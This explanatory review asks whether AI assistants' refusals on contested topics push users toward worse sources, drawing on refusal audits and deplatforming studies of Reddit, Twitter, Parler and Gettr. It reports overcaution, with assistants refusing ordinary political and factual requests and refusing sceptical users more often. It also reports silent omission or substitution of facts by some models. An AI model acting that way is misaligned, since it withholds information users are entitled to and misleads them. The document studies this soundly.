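# Do AI refusals on contested topics push users toward less reliable sources?

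## What counts as a refusal and how it could change what people read

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini things they once looked up on a search engine. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users. Developers train these systems to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but they have also limited what their assistants will say about politics, and at times about elections in particular. Timoneda suggests a commercial motive, since anyone can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's own position, while a refusal avoids that but is less helpful.

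Critics of refusals worry that someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe and gets no answer may end up in a social media group full of rumours. Defenders can reply that assistants make mistakes too, and that a voter is better off checking an election office's website than trusting a chatbot. Refusals could send people to either kind of source, and researchers have rarely measured directly which is more common.

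### Ways of not answering

Take the question "Does the measles vaccine cause autism?" The evidence says no. An assistant could reply in at least five ways.

| Reply | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Gives the information asked for | "No. Large studies compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children and found no higher rate of autism." |
| Refusal | Declines to give the information asked for | "I can't discuss that topic." |
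| Redirect | A refusal that names another source to consult | "I can't help with that. Please ask your doctor or see the World Health Organization's website." |
| Partial answer | Gives some of the information and leaves out the rest | "The idea comes from a 1998 paper that the journal later retracted. I can't comment on the vaccine's safety." |
| Hedge | Weakens the answer with doubt, or presents several sides without saying which the evidence favours | "Some parents believe there is a link, and health agencies say there isn't. It's a complicated debate." |

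The hedge looks like an answer, but a worried parent may learn no more from it than from the refusal.

Researchers define refusal differently, and the refusal rates they report depend heavily on the definition. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions, counts a reply as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and provides nothing of substance. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, uses a wider definition. The Board asked models for a yes or no and counted a reply that laid out both sides as a refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), 29.1% of replies to biology prompts were direct refusals. Adding indirect refusals (1.1%) and partial compliance (15.8%) would bring the figure to 46%.

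Another kind of non-answer is one that users can't see in the reply. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish "hard" censorship, an error message or a stated refusal, from "soft" censorship, in which the model silently omits something important. They asked 14 models to describe political figures and found refusals in 3.3% of 156,486 replies. To find the omissions, they had to check each description for facts that most of the other models mentioned, a comparison that ordinary users don't have.

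### Values, settled facts and open questions

A contested topic is one on which the public disagrees, whether or not the evidence is clear. The answer to "Should abortion be legal?" depends on values, so no source can settle it. An assistant that declines to pick a side withholds an opinion, but it can still explain the arguments and the current law. "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?" is just as politically sensitive, but it has an answer that anyone can check.

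Experts agree more on some factual questions than on others. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, so a both-sides reply on that point misleads users. The origin of the Covid-19 pandemic is still in dispute, so "the evidence does not settle this" is the accurate answer. A count of refusals that mixes these kinds of question is a poor measure of how much information users lose.

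### From a refusal to a changed belief

For a refusal to leave someone worse informed, several things have to happen in a row:

1. The user notices that the assistant has not answered, and either stops or looks elsewhere.
2. A user who looks elsewhere reaches some other source.
3. That source is more or less reliable than the answer the assistant withheld.
4. The user's beliefs change, and perhaps also the user's trust in the assistant.

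Displacement is the use of a substitute source because the first one disappeared or declined to answer. It depends on users noticing that something is missing, and they may not. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese model that called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Someone who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to look further. After an open refusal, the user at least knows that something is missing. Users who notice and then give up pick up no new falsehood, but they keep whatever they believed before.

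The source a user turns to after a refusal has to be compared with the answer the assistant would have given, which may have been poor. Timoneda found that Grok, xAI's assistant, never refused to discuss vaccine safety, but its answers to users who had presented themselves as moderately sceptical of vaccines averaged 3.7 on a scale where 0 is anti-vaccine and 10 is the scientific consensus. A redirect to a health agency would have served those users better.

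Each kind of evidence covers only some of these links. Studies of banned forums can follow people to their next platform but usually reveal little about what they came to believe. Accuracy tests of chatbots help compare sources but cannot show whether anyone switched between them. Experiments that show volunteers a refusal record their immediate reactions, which may not match what they would go on to read at home.

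### How often assistants decline

In 2024, *We Tested AI Censorship*, by Zeff and Germain for the technology site Gizmodo, put 20 sensitive prompts to five chatbots. Gemini declined 10; ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI declined 3 each; and Grok declined none. The four chatbots that refused anything all declined the same 3 prompts, which asked about popular porn sites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Only Gemini refused any political questions. It declined "Do undocumented immigrants help America's GDP?" and responded to the geography question "Where is Gaza" with a redirect, suggesting Google Search. Zeff and Germain did not intend the test as a conclusive study, and 20 hand-picked prompts cannot show how often chatbots refuse in everyday use.

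Chatbots in that period also refused more than 40% of prompts for controversial text that might offend some groups but was not meant to harm them, according to a report by Jacob Mchangama and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Their project, The Future of Free Speech, repeated the exercise a year later and found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI engaged more readily with a wider range of views.

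In a later, much larger audit, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system called AI Watchman to track refusals over time. They took 401 topics from the research list of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, reasoning that neutral, encyclopedic text should give a model little reason to refuse except the subject itself. Every two weeks, AI Watchman sent each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek after the words "repeat after me", then searched the replies for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat".

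Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, with DeepSeek at 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But DeepSeek refused far more often on the topics sensitive in China, at about 31% of pages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

The repeated runs also showed changes that no company had announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two abortion pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised its refusal rate for the category from zero to 20%. These percentages are based on a handful of pages, so a jump could be due to chance. Dai and colleagues therefore ran several pages through GPT-4.1 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page.

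Asking a model to repeat a text differs from asking it a question, because the user already has the text and a refusal withholds nothing from them. Copying also raises objections that a question would not, such as length. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models' refusal rates would be a little over 1%, and most of the gap between them would disappear. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated more than 380 longer articles, but the stated reason still shows how much the task affected the result. GPT-5 often declined to copy a page and offered a neutral summary instead, which might have been enough for someone with a question.

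The automated count can also be too low, because it misses silent refusals. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced text calling the island an "inalienable part of China", without indicating that it had replaced the passage.

Pan and Xu put 145 real questions on Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. DeepSeek refused about 36% in Chinese, close to AI Watchman's figure for sensitive topics, and GPT-4o refused none. They also rated about 22% of DeepSeek's responses completely inaccurate, so counting refusals alone would understate how much information its users were missing.

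In newer figures from 2026, refusal rates depend on the kind of question. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which a simulated user revealed a political leaning, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct reply. When asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time. The other five refused between 76% and 100% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 92% and Google's open model Gemma 4 at 100%. These rates count a balanced summary that states no view as a refusal. On climate change and vaccine safety, Gemma refused 16% and 9% of the time, respectively, while the other five almost never refused.

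The Oversight Board found something similar when it asked ten models in March 2026 for yes-or-no opinions on governments and leaders, such as whether the user should support them. The models refused 41% of the time. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost always gave an opinion, so some developers evidently made a different choice.

Explicit refusals are far rarer when users ask for information or writing help. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open medical questions across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested requests to write about issues in Sweden's 2026 election and counted 1,301 refusals in 146,350 outputs, or 0.9%. Personal details can raise the rate. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used prompts on political topics that included a biography of the user, and recorded refusal rates of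 17.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Luna.

None of these studies sampled the questions that real users type, and most tested the models directly rather than the finished apps. Still, their results are consistent. By 2026 the leading assistants seldom refused outright to state a settled scientific fact, and the high refusal rates came mostly from questions of value. If refusals do push people towards bad information, this is most likely to happen on subjects that a government censors, on elections, or when particular people use particular models.

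Gemma is an example of that last case. When asked about vaccine safety, it refused strongly sceptical users 47% of the time and everyone else between 0% and 5% of the time. The strongly sceptical users were also the most likely to have a poor source in mind already.

### Comparing people who lost a source with people who did not

Few researchers have followed users after a refusal, so much of the evidence comes from cases where some other source disappeared. Many of these involve deplatforming, in which a company removes an account, a community or a whole service that it hosts. Some of the people affected then move to fringe platforms such as Gab, Parler or Voat, which are social media sites with looser rules than the large ones.

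A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because online behaviour also changes for other reasons. Researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if members of a banned forum wrote ten abusive posts a month before the ban and six afterwards, while members of a similar forum that stayed open went from ten to nine, the estimated effect of the ban is the fall of four minus the fall of one, or three fewer posts a month. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more plausible if both groups followed similar trends before the ban.

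Self-selection is a harder problem. People who follow a banned community to a fringe platform already differ from those who stay behind, and may have been angrier or more committed all along. If they post more extreme material after the move, the new platform may have changed them, or the move may have gathered the most extreme members in one place. Studies of chatbots have the same problem. Suppose a survey found that people whom Gemma had refused held more false beliefs about vaccines than people it had answered. The refusals need not have caused the difference, since Gemma mostly refused people who already doubted vaccines.

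## Reddit's bans of r/The_Donald and r/Incels

Losing an online community is a bigger disruption than losing one answer from a chatbot, but it leaves much better records. Posts on Reddit are public, and many people keep their username when they move to another site, so researchers can compare what the same person wrote before and after the move. Reddit consists of forums, called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run within the company's rules. When a forum breaks those rules, the company can quarantine it, which hides it from search results and shows visitors a warning page before they enter. The company can also restrict who may post, or ban the forum, which closes it and removes its contents.

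In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that lost their subreddits and regrouped on their own websites. They examined whether the communities kept their size and whether their members became more hostile.

### How the two communities moved

r/The_Donald opened in June 2015 to support Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. At its peak it had almost 800,000 subscribers, according to Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*. Its members also harassed Trump's opponents and spread conspiracy theories. Reddit quarantined the forum in June 2019 after repeated reports that users were inciting violence. The moderators then set up a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it at the top of the subreddit, but most members stayed where they were. They left after 26 February 2020, when Reddit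 removed several moderators and stopped most users from starting new threads. The formal ban came on 29 June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once, and by then r/The_Donald had been silent for weeks. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore measured from the February restriction.

r/Incels was a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believed that their looks condemned them to rejection by women. Reddit quarantined it in late October 2017 and banned it two weeks later. A former core member created incels.co, and others organised the move on the chat service Discord.

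In both cases the leaders chose one destination and urged everyone to go there. Without such a plan, a forum's members might scatter or give up, so these two bans probably led to more displacement than most would.

### Fewer people and fewer posts

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected every available post from 120 days before each intervention to 120 days after it. Using a regression discontinuity design, they fitted one straight line to the daily counts on Reddit and another to those on the new website, then measured the jump between the two lines on the day of the intervention. This method has no comparison group, so it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the intervention. They left out the 15 days on either side of the intervention, when a rush of new registrations would have distorted the figures.

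The table gives the size of each jump as a percentage of the average day before the intervention.

| Daily measure | r/The_Donald to thedonald.win | r/Incels to incels.co |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

The fall can exceed 100% because it is measured against r/Incels' 120-day average, and the community was growing so quickly that its numbers on the day of the ban were well above that average. The fitted line for newcomers had reached about 225 a day by then, and the line for incels.co started at about 10. Measured from the level on the day of the intervention, posts fell by about 55% in both communities.

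The total number of users also fell in both communities. 80,002 accounts posted on r/The_Donald in the 120 days before the restriction, and 38,510 posted on thedonald.win in the 120 days after it. The incel community's total fell from 18,088 to 2,270.

Activity on thedonald.win later seemed to recover, probably because the community was reacting to the news. The daily number of posts grew by about 120 more each day than it had before the move, but this faster growth disappeared when Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded the days from 25 May 2020 onwards. On that date, police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, which set off protests across the United States.

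### Why posts per user rose

Users of the new sites posted more on average than users had on Reddit. This could be because the most active members were the ones who moved.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for Reddit usernames that also appeared on thedonald.win and incels.co. They found 8,651 matches for r/The_Donald, about 20% of thedonald.win's users, and 286 for r/Incels, about 13% of incels.co's users. The matched users had been unusually active on Reddit. Those from r/The_Donald had written an average of 127 posts in the 120 days before the restriction, compared with 37 for all users of the forum. For r/Incels, the averages were 320 for matched users and 20 for all users.

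For each matched user, they then calculated a log-ratio:

log₂(posts after the move ÷ posts before the move)

A value of 0 means no change, 1 means that the user posted twice as much, and −1 means half as much. The mean for r/The_Donald was −0.81, so a typical matched user posted about 57% as much as before (2^−0.81 ≈ 0.57). For r/Incels the mean was −0.53, or about 69%. Posts per user therefore rose because of self-selection, even though the people who moved became less active.

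The most active 25% of matched r/The_Donald users fell to about a quarter of their earlier activity, while the least active 25% roughly doubled theirs. Some of that contrast would have appeared even if users hadn't moved, because people tend to be quieter after an unusually busy period. But the contrast still counts against the fear that Reddit had energized a dedicated core of users.

Username matching misses everyone who picked a new name, and it can treat two strangers with the same name as one person. Thedonald.win let people reserve their Reddit usernames, which makes mistaken matches less likely there. The method also covers only people who posted on both sites, so the 57% applies only to members who moved, not to those who stopped posting altogether.

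### Whether the people who moved became more toxic

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured hostility with Google's Perspective API, a program that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.80 out of 1. They applied this measure to posts that mentioned each community's usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists for r/The_Donald and women and feminism for r/Incels.

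In the r/The_Donald community, the toxic share of these posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42%, from roughly 2% to 3%. It did not change significantly in the incel community. The r/The_Donald share then fell fast enough to undo most of the increase within 120 days, but the matched users showed no significant decline. The increase remained when the period after George Floyd's death was excluded.

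Self-selection explains part of this too. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* that people who had posted more toxic content on Reddit and took part in fewer other forums were more likely to start posting on the new site. But self-selection cannot explain everything, because the same matched users also changed. Among those with at least one toxic post on each site, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32%. They also used "we" 20% more often, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treat as a sign of stronger group identity.

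Thedonald.win had 55% fewer posts than the subreddit, but the toxic share was 42% higher, so it would have carried about 64% as many toxic posts about these targets (0.45 × 1.42). The true number may be lower, since members also mentioned their targets less often. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether a smaller, more toxic group does less harm than a larger, milder one.

Toxicity is also a poor guide to accuracy. An abusive post can be true, and a false claim about vaccines can be perfectly polite.

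### Members who stayed on Reddit

*Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of the shutdown of independent Reddit apps, notes that after Reddit bans hateful subreddits, usually only small numbers of users leave Reddit completely, while most continue in other forums on the site.

The best-known evidence on forum bans comes from *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017). In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where users ridiculed photographs of overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a forum for racist abuse of Black people. The researchers paired each regular user of these forums with a similar user of related forums that stayed open, matching them on account age, number of posts and votes received. About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10% of their matches. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%.

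Among users who stayed on Reddit, the use of hate words fell by at least 80% relative to the comparison group. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also identified more than 1,400 cases in which members of a banned forum sharply increased their posting in another subreddit. They found no significant rise in hate words there, from either the arrivals or the existing users.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier analysis included posts in the banned forums, so some of the fall happened because those forums closed. They studied the June 2020 bans, counting only comments that people made elsewhere on Reddit, and found that slurs fell by about 20% compared with other users. The reduction also appeared when they compared people within the same discussion, so it did not come only from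 a move to politer forums.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no mass departure from Reddit either. The heaviest users of the banned forums then commented 5% to 10% more on the rest of the site, depending on the estimate. Left-wing users accounted for this increase, possibly because they could find replacements on Reddit more easily than right-wing users could.

The results for r/The_Donald were worse. Trujillo and Cresci tracked its core users elsewhere on Reddit and found that they posted less after the quarantine and the restriction, but their comments became markedly more toxic. The studies may conflict partly because they used different measures. Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted slurs, and they note that a crude insult aimed at a politician can get a toxicity score of 0.99 without containing any hate speech.

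### Members who went to Voat

Voat, a fringe platform modelled on Reddit, ran from 2014 to December 2020. Former r/fatpeoplehate members rebuilt their forum there. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concede that Reddit had in a sense made these users "someone else's problem".

The share of a banned forum's users who move to a site like Voat seems to depend on what they had in common. In September 2018, Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening, a forum for QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret group of powerful child abusers conspired against Trump. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 32% of r/GreatAwakening's users left Reddit entirely and joined Voat, compared with 4% of r/fatpeoplehate's.

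The QAnon users who left Reddit were also almost as active on Voat as before, and they reconnected with one another there. Monti and colleagues linked any two users who had commented on the same post. Of the links in r/GreatAwakening, 16.7% reappeared on Voat, well above what chance would produce. For r/fatpeoplehate the figure was 9.4%, which chance could explain. The share of toxic comments rose in both groups, from 21% to 30% among the QAnon users and from 29% to 36% among the r/fatpeoplehate users.

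Two features of the comparison weaken the conclusion that conspiracy beliefs explain the difference. Voat was tiny in 2015, but by 2018 it had more users and several QAnon forums that r/GreatAwakening's members could move to. Monti and colleagues also could not observe most moves directly. They counted new accounts in the matching Voat forums over six months, subtracted the number expected from the earlier rate of arrivals, and assumed that the rest came from Reddit. Some may have come from elsewhere or read the subreddit without ever posting in it.

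Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, found a similar surge in activity. Posts and comments in the Voat forums that corresponded to r/fatpeoplehate rose from 180 in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days beginning with the ban. For r/GreatAwakening, they rose from 3,727 to 36,051. But after the r/fatpeoplehate ban, the share of posts about moving between sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, because other conversation grew faster. Researchers who estimate displacement from how often people mention it could therefore miss a large influx, or mistake complaints about censorship for one.

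The newcomers may also have changed Voat for people who had never belonged to a banned forum. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues studied six general Voat forums, on subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures, in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). The average toxicity score rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in mid-2018 and then levelled off. Over the whole period, Voat's humour forum scored 0.23, compared with 0.13 for its Reddit equivalent, while the technology forums on the two sites had almost identical scores.

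Newcomers did this without taking over the most prominent positions. In most months, fewer than 5% of them became as well connected as the top tenth of established users. Until 2018, they outnumbered the old members and mainly replied to one another. Later arrivals mixed more with existing users, but by then many of those users had joined after an earlier ban.

Tomašević and colleagues call their results descriptive. They could not tell which newcomers came from banned subreddits, and Voat's loose rules might have made it more toxic anyway.

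### Whether their information got worse

Most of this research measures how much and how rudely people post. Trujillo and Cresci come closer to the question of reliability, because they also rated the news articles that r/The_Donald's core users shared. After Reddit quarantined and restricted the subreddit, the articles these users posted elsewhere on Reddit were more politically extreme and came from less factual outlets.

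The sites that took in banned communities linked to questionable sources more often than Reddit did. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) checked links in posts about the 2020 US election against ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. Questionable sources made up 3% of the links on Reddit, 42% on Voat and 78% on Scored, which hosts the successor to r/The_Donald. The Scored figure needs some care because 58% of the links there went to Patriots.win, the successor community's own site, which counts as questionable.

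The gap between 3% and 78% does not measure how much worse information became for the people who moved, because the Reddit sample came from several political communities and leaned left, whereas r/The_Donald already spread conspiracy theories. A fair test would compare the links the same people saw before and after the move.

A ban can also send people towards better information. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examines r/exredpill, a support forum for people who want to leave the "manosphere", a group of anti-feminist communities that includes the incels. The number of newcomers to r/exredpill rose by 174% after Reddit banned r/Braincels, a later incel forum, and by 32% after it banned r/MGTOW, another manosphere forum. Some of these newcomers may not have come from the banned forums, since publicity about a ban can also attract other people.

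All of these studies rely on what people posted, but many members of a forum only read. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they would have classed someone who read thedonald.win every day without posting as having stayed on Reddit. Silent readers may have drifted away once the forum left a site they already used, or they may have followed it in large numbers, and post counts cannot show which happened.

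## Twitter's mass suspensions and the shutdown of Parler in January 2021

The Reddit studies could follow only people who posted. Twitter's mass suspensions and the shutdown of Parler, in the same week of January 2021, gave researchers another chance to see where an audience goes after an intervention. For one of the two, researchers had records of the sites people visited, so they could also count people who read without posting.

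On 6 January, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to try to overturn his election defeat. Twitter banned Trump two days later and also suspended about 70,000 other accounts. Parler, a fringe platform popular with Trump's supporters, went offline on 11 January, when Amazon stopped hosting it, and came back on 25 February with a different host. Twitter's users lost access only to the suspended accounts, whereas Parler's users lost access to the whole site while it was offline.

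### Followers who stayed on Twitter

Twitter said the suspended accounts mainly spread QAnon material and that one person often ran many of them (Los Angeles Times, *Twitter blocks 70,000 QAnon accounts after U.S. Capitol riot*, 2021). Therefore, probably far fewer than 70,000 people lost an account, but a much larger group followed them.

In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues studied those followers with a panel of more than 500,000 active users. They had checked the accounts against US voter records to make sure they belonged to real people. They could see how often each user posted links to websites known for misinformation before and after the suspensions.

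They found that the suspended users' misinformation disappeared from the site, as expected, and that their followers also shared less of it. Many other frequent sharers of misinformation left Twitter without being suspended. According to a university news release, *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), the panel included about 600 "super sharers", the 0.1% who had posted the most misinformation in the months before the riot, and their number fell by more than half. The release also reports that the number of users sharing QAnon content fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

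The followers may have shared fewer false stories without changing their minds. Much of what people share on Twitter is other people's posts, and the suspended accounts' posts were no longer there to share. Even so, anyone who relied on those followers for news would have seen fewer false stories.

McCabe and colleagues are confident that the suspensions reduced misinformation but say they cannot tell by how much. The riot itself may have embarrassed some people into silence, and false claims about the election had less purpose once Congress had confirmed the result. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that, in the study, the sharing of misinformation fell as soon as Trump won the 2016 election but stayed fairly high after the 2020 election until 6 January, so some of the later drop might have come anyway. Followers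 of the suspended accounts had also shared more misinformation than other users beforehand, which left them more room to cut back.

The study covers only Twitter. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the study of r/The_Donald and r/Incels, praised the Twitter study's methods to Miller and Hendrix but warned that a rise on other platforms may have cancelled out the fall.

### Whether Twitter's users became more extreme

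In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) followed a smaller group for longer. They began with a survey from late 2020 in which people gave their Twitter usernames and rated themselves from very liberal to very conservative. They then collected two years of these people's tweets and scored each account's political lean every day based on the news sites it linked to.

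The main analysis covers about 790 accounts that shared news in both 2020 and 2021. Buntain and Snegovaya estimated how sharply these accounts' news sharing shifted on 8 January, the day of Trump's ban, and whether it moved in a different direction afterwards. The suspensions affected all of Twitter, so no group of its users could serve as a comparison. The researchers therefore paired the accounts with Reddit accounts that had shown a similar political lean throughout 2020.

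Immediately after the suspensions, the Twitter users became more extreme, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*. Liberals and conservatives also moved further apart. The increase in extremity disappeared within a few weeks, and the users continued to drift towards the centre over the rest of 2021. The Reddit accounts instead became less extreme in January and showed no significant drift later. This difference makes it less likely that the news alone moved the Twitter users, although Buntain and Snegovaya do not conclude that the suspensions were the cause.

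They also found no widespread departure from Twitter. Of 1,778 accounts, 1,335 were still active when they last checked in April 2022, and only conservatives were significantly more likely than others to be no longer active. Few users linked to fringe platforms: 16 accounts had linked to Gab, Parler or the video site BitChute before the suspensions, and 23 did so afterwards, only two of them more than ten times.

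That last result is weak evidence against displacement, since people can read Gab without mentioning it on Twitter, and those who moved there completely would have stopped tweeting. The drift towards the centre likewise describes only people who stayed, and the conservatives who left may have gone in another direction. Moving to the centre also doesn't necessarily mean moving to accurate sources, because an outlet's politics don't determine its accuracy.

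### Where Parler's users went

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records of people's online visits, which the Reddit research lacked. The records came from two US panels run by the market research company Nielsen, which pays people to let software record what they do online. The panels covered 76,677 people on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones. The researchers could see every visit these people made to Parler and ten other fringe services, including Gab, the video site Rumble and the messaging app Telegram, whether or not they posted anything.

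Across the full panels, more people used fringe sites while Parler was down than before. But the riot had made these sites newsworthy, so the rise could have come from people who had never used Parler. To isolate the effect of the shutdown, the researchers compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 (135 on desktop and 209 on mobile) with people who had spent more than three minutes on other fringe sites that month but less than three on Parler (265 and 387). They matched the groups on demographics and activity before the shutdown.

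The study measured the chance that a person in each group visited a given type of site on a given day, first in December and then between 11 January and 25 February. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change among Parler users minus the change in the comparison group. The two groups followed similar trends during December, which makes the comparison more believable.

| Chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
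|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |
| Mainstream social media | No significant change | No significant change |

The figures in the table are percentage points. If Parler's desktop users had visited another fringe site on 20 of every 100 days before the shutdown, and the comparison group did not change, they would have visited one on about 31 afterward. The first two rows do not add up to the third because a person can visit Parler and Gab on the same day. The shift to other fringe sites was real but its size is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 16 points on desktop and 10 to 22 on mobile.

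The finding of "no significant change" for all fringe sites does not prove that the total stayed the same, because the sample had so few Parler users that a moderate rise or fall could have gone undetected. The measure counts a minute on Rumble and two hours on Parler as one day's visit each, so people may have kept visiting fringe sites while spending much less time there. It also does not show what people read.

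### What they found there

*Content Moderation at the Infrastructure Layer* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and Tucker, 2022) uses a different set of individual phone-use records and finds a less uniform response. A large share of Parler's users did not move to any alternative. Those who did were mainly heavy users who had already read a lot of partisan media, and they went mainly to Telegram. Other fringe platforms gained users briefly, then lost them.

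The two studies can both be right. The average would rise by 15.9 percentage points if about one Parler user in six started using another fringe site every day and the rest changed nothing. The average is therefore a poor guide to the typical user, who may not have moved to another fringe site.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that Parler users who moved to Telegram saw more misinformation and more partisan content than before. The Regulatory Review's *The Limits of Deplatforming* (2023), a summary of the paper, reports that exposure to disinformation also rose among Telegram users who had never been on Parler. These findings are among the clearest evidence that closing a source can leave some people with a worse one. They don't show that Parler's users were worse informed overall, because those who stopped using fringe platforms may have seen less misinformation and may have outnumbered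 those who moved to Telegram.

Public interest in the alternatives followed the same course. In *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) collected Google search figures for four platforms, scaled so that each platform's busiest month equals 100.

| Platform | December 2020 | January 2021 | February 2021 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
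| Parler | 3 | 100 | 8 | 1 |
| Gab | 3 | 100 | 19 | 6 |
| Telegram | 32 | 100 | 44 | 37 |
| MeWe | 7 | 72 | 6 | 3 |

Most of the surge was over within a month, though searches for Gab and Telegram stayed above their December level. MeWe, a social network with looser rules than Facebook's, had its busiest month in November. Facebook posts about Rumble typically explained why the writer was switching and where to find their new account. Buntain and colleagues found that Gab became more toxic after the suspensions, but their evidence is descriptive and doesn't show whether this came from new arrivals or from old members who had become angrier.

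### Banned Twitter users on Gettr

The people Twitter banned had more reason to move than their audience did, because they had lost their accounts and followers. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) looked for them on Gettr, a close copy of Twitter that opened in July 2021 and attracted the American far right. The study also included bans from outside January 2021.

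A study compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had working Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. Of those others, 69% were active on Twitter on an average day, so they evidently preferred Twitter when they had the choice.

An episode in January 2022 supports this. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr on 2 January, bringing a large number of new users, and quit ten days later after criticising its policies. Many of the newcomers then left, and so did some existing members. Users who had been on Gettr since its launch and were banned from Twitter had no account there to go back to, and they did not start leaving any faster.

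Some of the fivefold gap in activity may have existed before the bans, because Twitter may have banned people who posted more than most. Mekacher and colleagues could not check this because they could not see the banned users' old tweets. The study also left out everyone who never joined Gettr or joined under a new username, so it cannot show what share of banned users moved there.

On Gettr, the two groups wrote about similar subjects for the same audience. Their posts were about equally toxic, and neither group became meaningfully more toxic over time. Users with accounts on both platforms were more toxic on Twitter, especially when they mentioned political opponents, very few of whom were on Gettr. Toxicity therefore does not always rise when people move to a fringe platform, even though it rose after the r/The_Donald ban. But claims of fraud in the 2020 election and opposition to Covid-19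 vaccine mandates took up more of the conversation on Gettr than in the tweets of people who used both platforms, which matters for reliability.

### The attempt to take down Kiwi Farms

Parler's users scattered partly because the site was gone for more than six weeks. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns, was harder to take offline. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist, who then campaigned for technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected it from cyberattacks, withdrew on 3 September, and several other companies followed. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and again in October, but its owner brought it back each time.

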